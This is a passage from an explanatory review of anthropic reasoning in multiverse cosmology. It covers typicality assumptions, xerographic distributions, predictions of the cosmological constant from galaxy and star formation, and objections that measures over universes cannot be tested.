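Their likelihood also favours big universes, although they avoid any talk of random selection. If two theories both say that every cycle is red, but one has ten cycles and the other a thousand, their likelihoods are about 1% and 63% when p is 0.001. This favours the larger universe by a factor of more than 60, though no one has observed anything about its size. The presumptuous philosopher has the same preference for universes with more observers like us, but here it levels off once the existence of at least one is nearly certain.

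### Stating how typical we are

Two years later, in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) changed their approach. They accepted that in a very large universe, the probability that our data exist somewhere can't distinguish between theories. They separated third-person predictions, which are about the universe (for example, that it contains a thousand copies of our data), from first-person predictions, which are about what we will see next. If the copies are in different surroundings, no third-person theory can make a first-person prediction, because it doesn't specify which copy is us.

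Srednicki and Hartle introduced a "xerographic distribution", a term that recalls photocopying. If there are N copies of our data, the distribution is a list of probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_N that we are each of the copies, adding up to 1. Assuming that we are typical means setting each of them to 1/N, and any other list assumes that we are untypical in some way. To find the probability that we will see some result, we multiply the probability of that result at each copy's location by the probability that we are that copy, then add up the products. Srednicki and Hartle call the combination of a theory T and a distribution ξ a framework, and they say that observation tests only the whole framework (T, ξ).

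*The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) uses the equal distribution throughout, calling it the simplest and least informative choice while acknowledging that others are possible.

The distribution can also cover a wider class than our exact copies. Srednicki and Hartle run the red and blue model again with two versions. In the first, we are typical of the observers who see red, and the likelihood is the same as before. In the second, we are typical of all observers, and the likelihood is the fraction of red cycles multiplied by the probability that any observer exists. With ten cycles and p at 0.5, the four frameworks have these likelihoods:

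| Theory | Typical of those who see red | Typical of all observers |
|---|---|---|
| All ten red | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Two red | 75% | 20% |

Someone who starts with equal confidence in all four frameworks ends up about 68% confident that every cycle is red, which is between the 57% and 83% that the two versions give separately. The advantage of the method is that someone who is unsure about typicality can include that uncertainty in the calculation without settling the argument first.

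The table also shows a bias toward narrow reference classes. If only two cycles are red, the assumption that we are typical of those who see red beats the assumption that we are typical of everyone, by 75% to 20%. Srednicki and Hartle remark that this happens "trivially". The definition of the narrower class already includes the result we were supposed to explain. Shrinking the reference class to only people who saw what we saw will always raise the likelihood, so the higher likelihood gives us no reason to think that the narrow class is the right one.

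Srednicki and Hartle treat the theory T and the distribution ξ as independent, so the prior for a framework is the prior for T multiplied by the prior for ξ. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) identifies this independence as a crucial assumption. It works if ξ is a general rule, such as "typical of all observers". But such a rule gives probabilities only once a theory specifies which observers exist, and a rule like "typical of the observers on Jupiter" makes no sense in a theory where Jupiter has none.

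Another danger is that a convenient distribution can rescue nearly any theory. If a theory puts almost all observers in conditions unlike ours, we can assume that we are among the few exceptions. Srednicki and Hartle explicitly make this assumption for universes full of Boltzmann brains, because a framework in which we are probably such brains makes no reliable predictions about our future observations. They contrast this with an ordinary laboratory experiment. In a very large universe, some copies of the experiment give misleading results by bad luck, but all the copies are in the same physical situation, so no feature sets ours apart. In that case, assuming that we are typical is the only sensible option, and further measurements can confirm that we are.

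Carroll rejects this rescue for Boltzmann brains, as the previous section described, and prefers the statistician Radford Neal's approach, called full non-indexical conditioning. In this approach, we use all our data, including our memories, and treat ourselves as a random draw only from observers with exactly the same data. Our data include the fact that we are human, so Jovians make no difference. This is the same class as Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal one, and it limits the freedom to choose a convenient distribution because two observers may get different treatment only if their data differ.

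### Does assuming typicality give the best fit?

Azhar (2018), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, extended the red and blue model to compare many frameworks at once. He let the probability of observers differ between regions and considered every possible pattern of colours. He also let the xerographic distribution ignore some regions, so that we might, for example, be typical only of the observers in the first two cycles. He uses "the principle of mediocrity" to mean that we are typical of all the observers anywhere in the multiverse who see what we see.

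He first shows that, for any fixed theory, no other distribution he considered gives our data a higher likelihood. With this reference class, the likelihood is the probability that someone somewhere sees red. Leaving out regions can only remove chances for that to happen, and adding observers who see blue can only reduce our share of the reference class.

His second result is that this no longer holds if the theories differ as well. Take three cycles, with the same chance p of observers in each:

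- If one cycle is red and we assume mediocrity, the likelihood is p.
- If the first two cycles are red and we are typical only of the observers in those two cycles, the likelihood is p(2 − p), which is always larger unless p is 0 or 1. At p = 0.5 it is 0.75, against 0.5.
- If two cycles are red and we are typical of all observers, the likelihood is (2/3)p(p² − 3p + 3). At p = 0.5 this is about 0.58, so it beats mediocrity with one red cycle. At p = 0.9 it is about 0.67 and loses to it. The two are equal at about p = 0.63.

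Azhar concludes that we shouldn't insist in advance that we are typical, but should find the framework with the highest probability given the data and infer from it how typical we are.

Despite the second result, likelihoods alone can never make us give up mediocrity. In both comparisons, the framework that beats mediocrity also has a better theory, one with more red cycles. Combining that theory with mediocrity gives a likelihood of p(2 − p), which equals the winner's in the first comparison and exceeds it in the second. The first result guarantees that for any framework without mediocrity, the one that combines the same theory with mediocrity has at least as high a likelihood.

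The result matters only if something else has already ruled out the version with mediocrity. Azhar describes a theory in which Boltzmann brains with our data outnumber ordinary observers. Combined with mediocrity, the theory fits our present data very well, but it also predicts that our next observations will be disordered. A physicist who wants to keep the theory may therefore consider it only together with the assumption that we are untypical. Azhar thinks this is fair while the status of mediocrity is uncertain.

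## Checking a measure against our own universe: the cosmological constant

The cosmological constant, Λ, is the usual test case for checking a measure with a single observation. Unlike the invented red and blue cycles, it has a measured value. We can think of Λ as the energy density of empty space. It makes up about 70% of the density of our universe and matter the other 30%, so Λ is about 2.3 times the present density of matter.

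### From a spread of universes to a prediction

Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, give the recipe as

P_obs(Λ) = P(Λ) A(Λ) / ∫ P(Λ) A(Λ) dΛ

The prior P(Λ) is how common universes with each value of Λ are, before weighting by observers. A(Λ) is the average number of astronomers in such a universe who measure Λ. The integral makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is Vilenkin's rule for civilisations, applied to a constant that varies continuously.

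Suppose x is the cosmological constant Λ divided by its value in our universe, universes are spread evenly over x ≥ 0, and the number of observers in each falls off as e^(−x/10). Universes with x near 0 have the most observers each, but the median observer measures an x of about 7. The range from 1 to 20 contains more observers in total than the range from 0 to 1 because it is nineteen times as wide. The chance that a randomly chosen observer measures our value or less is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

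If the universes are infinite, A(Λ) is infinite too, and someone has to choose a cutoff. Martel and colleagues say they had not thought this problem through, but they suggest counting astronomers per fixed amount of ordinary matter.

### Page's score

Page (2006), in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, proposes a score for judging whether a probability such as 9.5% is low enough to worry about. He calls it the "typicality" of an observation, a different use of the word from "true of almost all". For a quantity that can take any value, we find the probability of a value at or below ours and the probability of a value at or above it, then double the smaller. In the example, doubling 9.5% gives a score of 19%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen observation would be at least as extreme as ours, in either direction.

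If a theory is right, its scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a score below 0.01 comes up one time in a hundred. Page says such a score rules the theory out at the 99% confidence level, but he prefers to use the scores as likelihoods in Bayes's theorem.

The calculation changes slightly for a quantity with only a few possible values, because both tails of a value include the value itself. In Page's example, a theory gives −1 a probability of 0.2, 0 a probability of 0.35 and +1 a probability of 0.45. The smaller tail is then 0.2 for −1, 0.55 for 0 and 0.45 for +1. The score is the total probability of the values whose smaller tail is no larger than that of the value we observe. It is 0.2 for −1, 0.65 for +1 (0.2 plus 0.45) and 1 for 0.

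A theory gives our exact value of a continuous quantity a probability of zero, so that probability can't serve as a score. The probability density depends on the choice of variable, so the expansion rate H and its square would give different likelihoods for the same data. Page's score is the same for both, but it doesn't reward precision. A theory that spread Λ evenly from 0 to 2 times our value would score 1, and so would one that spread it evenly from −999 to 1,001 times our value. An ordinary likelihood would favour the first by a factor of 1,000. The score is therefore better at identifying a bad theory than at choosing between two acceptable ones. Page also admits that when a theory predicts several quantities, there is no unique way to choose which of them, or which combination, to score.

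### Weinberg's limit

Physicists can estimate some contributions to the energy of empty space, and the estimates are far larger than observations allow. Weinberg (1996), in *Theories of the Cosmological Constant*, considers only quantum effects at energies below 100 billion electronvolts, where physicists know the laws well. Some other term has to cancel even these effects to 56 decimal places.

In 1987 Weinberg asked how large Λ could be if galaxies are to form. A positive Λ speeds up the expansion of space, and once it dominates, matter that hasn't yet clumped together never will. In his simple model, a patch that was denser than average by a fraction δ when the microwave background formed will collapse only if

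Λ < (500/729) ρ δ³

where ρ is the average density of matter at that time. The cube arises because weak patches collapse late. If a patch is 1% denser than average, space has to grow about a hundredfold before the excess becomes large, and the average density meanwhile falls by a factor of a million. With matter about a billion times denser then than now, this patch will collapse if Λ is below about 690 times the present matter density. If the patch is only 0.3% denser, the limit is about 19 times.

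Λ has little effect on a galaxy that has already formed, so the limit depends on the earliest galaxies. Some galaxies existed when matter was 125 times denser than it is today, so a Λ much smaller than that could not have prevented all galaxies from forming. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, uses an earlier date for the first galaxies and gets about 200 times the present matter density, or nearly 90 times the measured Λ. *On Anthropic Solutions of the Cosmological Constant Problem* puts his original limit at 100 to 1,000 times the critical density, the total density of a universe with flat space. Weinberg calls the limit a big improvement on an error of 120 orders of magnitude, "but not good enough".

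### Why the prior is flat near zero

Weinberg's limit needs only the observer weight, A(Λ), but a prediction also needs a prior, P(Λ). Weinberg and his colleagues assume that the prior is constant over the values of Λ that allow galaxies. Rather than relying on the principle of indifference, they argue that these values make up a tiny part of the range particle physics would lead us to expect, and that any smooth curve is nearly flat over a small enough interval. By Weinberg's 1996 figures, galaxies can form over only about one part in 10^54 of the expected range. If the prior fell by half over the whole range, it would change by a similarly tiny fraction over the values that allow galaxies.

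Martel and colleagues use an analogy to argue that we should not expect the prior to have a peak or a dip at exactly Λ = 0. The distribution of temperatures in Antarctic ice must drop to nothing at absolute zero and at the melting point, the limits of its range. But nothing special happens to ice at zero degrees Fahrenheit, so we expect the distribution to pass smoothly through that temperature. As far as anyone knows, Λ = 0 is just as unremarkable, because it requires an accidental cancellation between unrelated terms.

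This is a better justification than most even spreads over constants have. It doesn't need an upper end to the range of Λ, and it holds under most changes of variable, since a prior that is flat in Λ near zero is also flat there in any smooth, reversible function of Λ whose slope isn't zero at Λ = 0. That excludes variables such as the logarithm or the fourth root of Λ, which make zero special. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) still uses a flat prior, over both negative and positive values, and describes it as fairly insensitive to the underlying physics, while treating most other cosmological priors as much more dependent on theory.

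Garriga and Vilenkin's *On likely values of the cosmological constant* disputes the assumption. Suppose the energy of empty space comes from a field φ whose potential energy V is almost flat, and every starting value of φ is equally likely. Where V changes more slowly, more values of φ fall within a given range of Λ, so that range is more probable. The prior is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the slope of V. Because V is so flat, φ can vary greatly even within the narrow range of Λ that allows galaxies, so the slope, and with it the prior, may vary too. In their example, V is a gentle ramp with ripples on it.

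In *A Priori Probability Distribution of the Cosmological Constant*, Weinberg replies that this depends on why V is flat. If V is flat because φ is stretched out enormously, the ripples are stretched too, and the values that allow galaxies take up a tiny part of one ripple, where the slope hardly changes. The prior does vary if V is flat because the ramp and ripples are very shallow, while the ripples keep their width. He considers such cases exceptional, but which kind occurs in nature depends on a theory that physicists don't have.

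The string landscape presents a different difficulty. It allows only a discrete set of values of the cosmological constant, and bubbles with neighbouring values can form at hugely different rates, which makes the prior jagged. Olum and Schwartz-Perlov (2007), in *Anthropic prediction in a large toy landscape*, calculated the prior for a simplified landscape with about 10^500 vacua. They found that it can behave as if it were flat in a wide class of landscapes, depending on their parameters. A flat prior is therefore a reasonable assumption, but the underlying theory could turn out not to give one.

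### What physicists predicted before 1998

When Weinberg published his limit, a galaxy count had put Λ's share of the total density at about 0.1, with an uncertainty range of −0.3 to 0.3. Physicists recognised that this was too small for his kind of explanation, and most believed Λ was exactly zero.

By 1995 several people had realised that observation should be compared with the values of Λ that are common among observers, not with the limit, because few observers live where galaxies can barely form. Vilenkin, in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, argued that if most large galaxies form late, the most probable values of Λ are up to about 10 times the matter density. The British cosmologist George Efstathiou calculated how the number of bright galaxies depends on Λ. By Weinberg's account, he found that this number drops about tenfold by the time Λ reaches 7 to 9 times the matter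 density, so the average value observers measure should be no more than roughly that.

Vilenkin objected that Efstathiou counted only the galaxies present in each universe when its expansion rate matched ours, instead of all the galaxies that ever form there. A universe with a large Λ never slows to our expansion rate, so this procedure leaves out the large values, which it was supposed to show are improbable. (Vilenkin's text says that it leaves out the "smaller" values, which appears to be a slip.) Weinberg thought the choice of time would make little difference if most galaxies had already formed when Efstathiou counted them.

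His own 1996 estimate was discouraging. He showed that the average Λ measured by observers must be at least 1.3 times the matter density at the time when typical galaxies collapse. If they collapsed when the universe was half its present size, matter was eight times denser than it is today, so the average Λ is more than 10 times today's matter density. Observations in 1996 allowed at most about 3 times today's matter density. The explanation could work only if most galaxies formed late, although the median Λ is lower than the average and so closer to the observed range.

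Martel and colleagues made the most careful prediction, in a paper circulated in January 1997 and published in a journal in 1998. They modelled each lump of matter as a dense sphere surrounded by a less dense shell, and calculated what fraction of matter eventually falls into lumps big enough to form galaxies. They took the strength of the early lumps from the COBE satellite's map of the microwave background. They assumed a flat prior, a fixed number of astronomers per unit of matter in galaxies, and no variation in the other constants.

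They then asked what Λ would have to be for our universe to sit exactly at the median. The answer depends on the expansion rate and on how big a lump has to be before it can produce astronomers. With a Hubble constant of 70 (the present expansion rate, in kilometres per second per megaparsec), they found:

| Smallest lump that counts | Λ as a multiple of matter density | Λ's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
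| Globular cluster (a small, dense ball of stars) | 12.1 | 92% |
| Bright inner part of a large galaxy | 6.1 | 86% |
| Small group of galaxies | 4.0 | 80% |

Several indirect lines of evidence already suggested a share of about 65%, and the paper compares its results with them. An early supernova measurement suggested less than 50%, but the paper sets this aside as too preliminary. Martel and colleagues also said in advance that if Λ turned out to be more than two orders of magnitude below the average, their argument would fail to explain why it is so small. They added that success could not confirm the existence of other universes, since we see only one.

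In 1998 two teams studying distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, with Λ making up about 70% of its total energy density. Physicists using this argument had earlier predicted that Λ would probably be positive and no more than a few hundred times the density of matter. Calculations from 1995 to 1997 lowered that limit to roughly 10 times, with a central estimate two or three times too high. The physicists who made the later calculations also knew of hints that Λ was not zero. The prediction was still a success, because most physicists had expected Λ to be zero, and the argument would have failed if it had been. *Naturalness* (2022), a review by particle physicists, says that this apparent success sets a high bar for rival explanations.

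The best-known probabilities were calculated afterwards. In 2000 Weinberg put the chance that vacuum energy makes up 70% or less of the universe's energy density at 5% to 12%. Page's score is twice that, 10% to 24%. Others found a worse fit, and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) cites a 2004 calculation in which the median is about 20 times our value. *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) acknowledges that a looser limit can make our value look about a thousand times too small, though this is far better than a mismatch of 10^123.

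*Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* separates two arguments that people often confuse. The first is that Λ must be small enough for galaxies to form, which follows from our seeing galaxies, whether or not other universes exist. The second is that Λ should be typical of the values that observers measure. Only the second argument tests a measure, and it gave the 5% to 12% figure.

### Counting stars

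Calculations in the 1990s used collapsed matter as a stand-in for observers, while later ones follow the gas until it forms stars. In 2018 a team led by Luke Barnes, who defends a finite range for the constants in *A Reasonable Little Question*, ran variants of EAGLE, a computer simulation of galaxy formation. They set Λ to values between 0 and 300 times ours and ran the simulations to a cosmic age of 20.7 billion years.

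They tried three rules for when observers appear. In the first, observers appear 5 billion years after a star forms. In the second, the rate at which they appear depends on how many stars are still in the long, stable phase of their lives. The third also gives more weight to stars rich in heavy elements, which rocky planets need. They combined each rule with three ways of comparing universes, which were weighting by mass and the causal patch and causal diamond measures described earlier. Weighting by mass makes each bit of matter equally likely to be in a universe with any value of Λ. They used a flat prior throughout.

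Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024), in *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, compare these results with their own. They built a mathematical model of how gas cools and forms stars inside haloes, the clumps of dark matter that contain galaxies. The model needs much less computation than a simulation, so they could vary Λ from 0 to 100,000 times its value in our universe and add up all the stars that would ever form.

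The fraction of ordinary matter that ends up in stars is 23% in our universe and peaks at about 27% when Λ is about a tenth of its observed value. With a much smaller Λ, haloes keep merging and spreading out, so their gas is thinner and cools more slowly. With a much larger Λ, haloes are dense and make stars efficiently, but they are small and few. The fraction falls slowly as Λ increases past the peak, dropping below 5% only when Λ is more than 100 times its observed value.

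Our value is therefore close to the best one for making stars, but observers should still expect a much larger one. If the fraction stays above 5% up to 100 times our value, the range from 1 to 100 contributes at least 99 × 5%, or about 5 in arbitrary units, while the range from 0 to 1 contributes at most 0.27. Even if we ignore everything above 100, the chance of a value as low as ours is only about 5%. When Sorini and colleagues include the larger values, they find a median of 539 times our value and a 0.52% chance of one as low as ours. Page's score is about 1%.

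| Calculation | Median Λ, in multiples of ours | Chance of our value or less | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars formed by 15 billion years, semi-analytic model (2017) | 9 to 12 | 6.7% to 9.7% | 13% to 19% |
| EAGLE simulations, by mass (2018) | 45 to 59 | 1.9% to 2.5% | 4% to 5% |
| EAGLE simulations, causal patch (2018) | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86% to 93% | 14% to 28% |
| EAGLE simulations, causal diamond (2018) | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73% to 90% | 20% to 54% |
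| Enzo simulations, up to 100 times our Λ (2022) | 8 | 12.9% | 26% |
| Sorini and colleagues' model (2024) | 539 | 0.52% | 1% |

The calculations that compare universes by mass or by total stars all find that our value of Λ is low, but they disagree about how low. They differ mainly in how quickly star formation declines as Λ grows. Sorini and colleagues checked whether their result depends on stars that form in the distant future. When they stopped counting stars at 20.7 billion years, as in EAGLE, the chance of a value as low as ours rose only to 0.7%.

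Their model leaves out the jets and winds from large black holes, which heat gas and suppress star formation. Including them might reduce the number of stars in universes with a large Λ, because most stars there form late, and bring the prediction closer to our value. But if ordinary star formation ends after about 10 trillion years, universes with a small Λ lose more stars and the fit gets worse. An early version of the work, *Do Anthropic Arguments Really Work?* (Sorini 2022), put the most probable Λ at 400 to 500 times ours, while the later paper puts it at about 800 times.

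Bousso and Leichenauer warn in *Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2008) that Lars Hernquist and Volker Springel's star-formation model becomes unphysical if extended to very different universes, because it would then predict that a larger Λ increases star formation at all times. Sorini and colleagues' model is based on that one, although they changed it to make it more accurate at late times. The 0.5% chance depends on the model being right far from the conditions in which anyone has checked it.

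The model does better at explaining when we live. About 32% of the stars that will ever form in our universe already exist, so we are not unusually early or late. But it doesn't explain why we live when Λ and matter have similar densities, a coincidence that occurs only for values of Λ close to ours. If Λ were 100 times larger, half of all stars would have formed by about 20 billion years after the Big Bang, when Λ would be about 10^14 times denser than matter.

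### What a low score counts against

A score of 1% counts against a whole framework in Srednicki and Hartle's sense, which here means the prior, observer weight, reference class, star-formation model and fixed constants together. If Sorini and colleagues are right, the argument has failed by the standard that Martel and colleagues set in 1997, because our value is more than 100 times smaller than even their median. Bousso and Leichenauer likewise say that a theory is ruled out if only a very small fraction of observers would measure our values.

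Λ as an energy density is proportional to the fourth power of an energy scale. If we spread probability evenly over that scale instead of over Λ, the prior for Λ is proportional to Λ^(−0.75), which favours small values. Sorini and colleagues then get a median of 2.8 times our value and a 39% chance of a value as low as ours, so Page's score rises to 78%. A milder change, to Λ^(−0.1), raises it only to 2%. They decline to adopt the better-fitting prior because they have no independent reason for it, and choosing a prior for its fit doesn't test anything. The Λ^(−0.75) prior also makes zero special and can't be extended to negative values, which arise readily in string theory.

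**The observer weight.** In the EAGLE results by mass, changing the rule for when observers appear moves the chance only from 1.9% to 2.5%. The uncertainty about life may be greater than these rules allow for, but it affects the chance only if the fraction of stars with observers depends on Λ. If that fraction is one in a billion in every universe, it cancels out.

**The measure and the reference class.** The choice between mass, patch and diamond matters much more. With the 5-billion-year delay, the causal diamond scores 54% and the comparison by mass scores about 4%. If someone began with equal confidence in both and used the scores as likelihoods in the way Page suggests, this single observation would make them 93% confident in the causal diamond. The causal measures favour small values because a large Λ puts a horizon close to each observer, with little matter inside it. *Anthropic Origin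 of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* (2015) presents the Λ prediction as an advantage of the causal patch.

Sorini and colleagues find the motivation for these measures obscure. They see no reason to leave out one of two galaxies on opposite sides of our sky, since both can have observers even if they are too far apart to have affected each other. They also think the measures are biased against observers who live early, when horizons are small. The motivation comes from puzzles about quantum theory and horizons, not from Λ, so the measures weren't simply designed to fit its observed value. But the value of Λ can't settle whether that motivation is sound, which is a question for a theory of quantum gravity.

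Sorini and colleagues conclude that either the whole approach is invalid or parameters other than Λ vary too. Letting others vary doesn't necessarily help. Martel and colleagues point out that if the other constants vary independently of Λ, their result still gives the probability of each value of Λ in universes whose other constants match ours. So a low score stays low in a larger multiverse if we condition on everything else we have measured. To avoid this, either the other constants must be correlated with Λ, or we must widen the reference class to include observers who measure different constants.

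Widening the class can make our universe less typical. Weinberg's limit on Λ is proportional to the cube of Q, the strength of the early lumps in matter, so universes with a Q ten times larger can form galaxies with a Λ a thousand times larger. With a flat prior for Λ, this gives them about a thousand times the weight, before accounting for how common each value of Q is. *Anthropic Origin of the Neutrino Mass from Cooling Failure* lists this among the shortcomings of Weinberg's argument. Observers should see larger values of both Q and Λ than we do, unless the prior for Q favours small values or life becomes impossible just above our Q. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* estimates that our values of both are about two orders of magnitude below the most likely ones, although it grants that their natural values are much further from what we observe.

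### Negative Λ

Almost all these figures leave out universes with a negative Λ, which stop expanding and collapse. Martel and colleagues did not try to include them, and Sorini and colleagues leave them for later work. Weinberg neglects them because collapse cuts short the time available for life, while stars in a universe with a positive Λ can support life for much longer.

By Weinberg's formula, a universe with a negative Λ of the same size as ours would last about 35 billion years. The lifetime is inversely proportional to the square root of the size of Λ, so it is about 10 billion years at −12 times our value. As a rough estimate, if universes with Λ between −12 times our value and 0 turned a fifth of their ordinary matter into stars, they would contain about 5% of all observers in Sorini and colleagues' distribution. All of these observers would measure a value below ours, so the chance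 of observing our value or less would rise from 0.5% to about 5%, and Page's score from 1% to about 10%.

The prediction for positive values would be no better than before. If we ignored the sign of Λ, our value would still be among the smallest 1%. The estimate could also be too high or too low. Bousso and Leichenauer include negative values in their model, but star formation speeds up so much near the final collapse that they had to cut it off by hand.

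### If dark energy changes with time

The recipe treats Λ as a constant. If astronomers established that dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, changes with time, a single number would no longer describe it. The observer weight would depend on dark energy's whole history, and the prior would have to cover its rate of change as well as its present value.

In the field model that Weinberg and Garriga and Vilenkin debated, the energy stays nearly constant if the potential is flat enough. Weinberg's argument for a flat prior holds however flat the potential is, so it gives no reason to expect a change in the energy that astronomers could only just detect. Such a change would require a slope close to the largest one that still keeps the energy roughly constant. That would be a strange coincidence unless steep slopes are much more common than shallow ones, so the test would need a prior for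 the slope.

A changing energy wouldn't by itself explain why the energy is small. Weinberg examined models in which the energy falls as a field rolls down its potential, and found that a constant in the potential still has to be adjusted to match the energy to today's matter density. Adding an ordinary particle-physics energy to the potential would also spoil these models. Sorini and colleagues say that such models move the problem from Λ to another parameter, whose value then needs its own prior.

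## The objection that no measure over universes can be tested

By one estimate, only 0.5% of observers would measure a cosmological constant as small as ours, but this result counts against the measure only in combination with other assumptions. Many critics doubt that any observation could test the measure by itself, and this doubt is older than modern cosmology.

David Hume raised this objection in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779. The character Philo is answering the argument that an orderly universe must have had a designer, as a house has an architect. He replies that we infer an architect from a house because we have seen people build houses. To reason this way about the universe, he says, we would need "experience of the origin of worlds", but we know only one world and nobody saw it begin.

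In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar point about probability, which he understood as the proportion of things of some kind that turn out a certain way. He wrote that we could discuss the probability of one arrangement of nature if universes were "as plenty as blackberries", so that we could shake some up in a bag, draw a sample and count how many had that arrangement. Even then, he wrote, we would live in a larger universe that contained the bag, and the idea of probability would not apply to that one. Eternal inflation has this difficulty. It would produce many universes, but its predictions can still depend on how the whole process started, which happened only once.

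The modern objection combines four claims:

- Nobody can observe how often each kind of universe occurs.
- Our universe is a single data point.
- Different combinations of assumptions lead to the same prediction.
- Some facts about the universe stay hidden whatever we observe.

A reply that deals with one of these can leave the others standing, and the evidence for them is of very different kinds.

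### No frequencies to observe

Anyone who doubts that a die is fair can roll it 600 times and see whether about 100 rolls come up six. Nobody can run such a test on universes. If a measure covers merely possible universes, as the canonical measure does, there are no frequencies to check. If eternal inflation is real, the frequencies depend on a cutoff, and nearly all the bubble universes are too far away for their light to reach us. Cosmologists have rejected some cutoffs for giving absurd results, but they judged those results against our own surroundings.

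Azhar and Butterfield name the philosopher John Norton among those who have questioned how to define and justify these measures. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), Norton argued that probability is the wrong tool when we know nothing. Suppose we have no idea where a constant lies between 0 and 100. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives the constant a 1% chance of lying between 0 and 1, so we should be nearly certain that it lies somewhere else. Norton objects that ignorance can't justify being nearly certain of anything. Lacking support for a claim is different from having support for its denial, and a measure can't represent that difference if the sizes of its parts must add up to the size of the whole. His objection applies to spreading probability evenly over the constants, but it has much less force against a measure derived from a theory of how universes form.

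Some people conclude more broadly that cosmology can't be a science, because any law of cosmology would have only one instance. Azhar and Butterfield answer that a science doesn't need laws whose instances are universes. Cosmologists work out what the universe was like one second after the Big Bang from laws about matter and radiation, which have countless instances. This is a good defence of cosmology, but it doesn't help a measure over universes, which is a claim whose only instances are universes.

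Carroll calls it "a bit defeatist" to say that we have no right to any expectations about universes because we have seen only one. The universe is a physical system, so he thinks we can still look for a sensible measure on its possible states. He uses the measure only to find clues, which avoids the problem of missing frequencies. But when our universe turns out to be special, he looks for missing physics rather than a better measure, so it is hard to see what observation could show a measure used this way to be false.

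### One universe as one data point

A single observation usually tells us little about a distribution. If a coin might have a 50% or a 60% chance of landing heads, one head favours 60% by only 1.2 to 1. Getting 600 heads in a thousand tosses favours it by about 550 million to 1.

However, one observation can be enough to reject a hypothesis that makes it extremely improbable, if a rival hypothesis makes it likely. Suppose someone proposed that the state of the early universe was picked at random, with every region of phase space weighted by its canonical size. By Carroll's entropy figures, the chance of a state like the actual one would be about e^(-10^122). Almost any theory in which the universe had to begin in a simple state would make the actual state more probable. So our one universe is enough to refute the canonical measure as an account of how the initial state was picked. It doesn't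 refute those who use the measure as a yardstick, because they never claimed that the state was picked at all.

Confirming a measure is much harder than ruling one out. Physicists have calculated probabilities for inflation that range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If astronomers established that inflation happened, this would count overwhelmingly against a theory that gave it a probability of 10^-80. But it would favour a theory that gave it 0.99996 over one that gave it 0.9 by only 1.1 to 1.

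Carroll (2018) argues in *Beyond Falsifiability* that cosmologists already use Bayesian reasoning to learn from one universe. He describes four views of the cosmological constant, Λ, that physicists could have held before 1998. Some mechanism might set it to exactly zero, or to a small nonzero value. It might be small by chance, which almost nobody believed. Or it might vary across a multiverse and be small here because galaxies couldn't form otherwise. The discovery that cosmic expansion is accelerating reduced confidence in the popular view that Λ is exactly zero and raised confidence in the others, including the multiverse.

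An example with invented numbers shows how the measure matters. Suppose physicists had given 70% to a mechanism that makes Λ exactly zero, 20% to one that makes it small, and 10% to the multiverse. Suppose also that a nonzero Λ no larger than ours was 5% likely under the small-value mechanism and 10% likely under the multiverse, which is close to Weinberg's estimate. After the discovery, the small-value mechanism and the multiverse would have 50% each. But if the measure made such a value only 0.5% likely in the multiverse, the multiverse's probability would fall from 10% to about 5%. The observation therefore bears on the measure, although someone who began with other priors, or blamed the calculation of star formation, could reach a different conclusion.

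Barnes takes a similar approach in *Testing the Multiverse* (2017), which treats a multiverse as an extension of existing theories and asks how observations of this universe can test it. In this Bayesian reasoning, a probability expresses how strongly something is supported, so nobody has to count universes. This answers Peirce's objection and the worry about a single data point. Norton's objection still applies wherever the probabilities come from ignorance.

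Including more constants might provide more data points, but each one also enlarges the measure. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, by Lee Smolin, reports a calculation by Michael Graesser and colleagues in which the probability of a Λ as small as ours is around 10% when only Λ varies. If Q, the strength of the early lumps in matter, varies too, the probability drops to about one in ten thousand. Smolin takes this as proof that the method is unreliable, but one could also take it as strong evidence against the assumptions under which Q varies. Both readings seem right, because the result distinguishes between the two sets of assumptions, but nobody has independent grounds for choosing between them.

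### Different assumptions, same prediction

*Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse* (Azhar 2016) gives the best worked evidence that observations may fail to distinguish between rival sets of assumptions. It uses the dark-matter models described in the first section, in which the amounts of several kinds of dark matter vary from region to region. Azhar calculates how many kinds we should expect under different distributions of those amounts, conditions, and assumptions about how typical we are.

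He begins with no condition. He divides the possible amounts of each kind into equal steps and supposes that the peak of the distribution, the most probable combination of amounts, is equally likely to fall anywhere. Each kind then lands on a step at random, like a ball thrown into one of several boxes. With three kinds and ten steps, one kind is alone at the highest amount 85.5% of the time, two kinds share it 13.5% of the time, and all three do 1% of the time. If we are typical, we should therefore expect one dominant kind. This result holds only when there are many more steps than kinds. With a hundred kinds and ten steps, about ten kinds would share the highest amount.

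Next, Azhar keeps only regions where the total amount matches ours. If the amounts of all the kinds follow the same bell curve, the most probable way to reach that total is for every kind to contribute equally. For two kinds whose curves each have a width of one fifth of the observed total, a three-to-one split is 21% as probable as an even one if the amounts are independent, and 4% as probable if they have a correlation of 0.5. So we might expect a single dominant kind if we are untypical.

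The shape of the distribution matters too. When Azhar puts more weight on values far from the centre, an even split becomes untypical, and the most probable split is about 3.5 to 1.5 in one case and 3.7 to 1.3 in another.

He also tries a weaker condition, in which regions with more dark matter get less weight, on the assumption that observers are rarer there. The number of kinds is now something to predict. If the amounts are independent, and with some simplifying choices, it is

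N = X / (X − 1)

X is the square of the ratio of the width of the observer-weight curve to the width of the curve for each kind. If X is 2, there should be two kinds, and if X is very large, there should be one. If the correlation is 0.25 and X is 2.5, the calculation gives two answers, two kinds or five. If we suppose that our region has 14% more dark matter than the most probable amount, the answer becomes seven.

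| Condition | One dominant kind if we are | Two equal kinds if we are |
|---|---|---|
| None | typical | untypical |
| Total matches ours, bell curves | untypical | typical |
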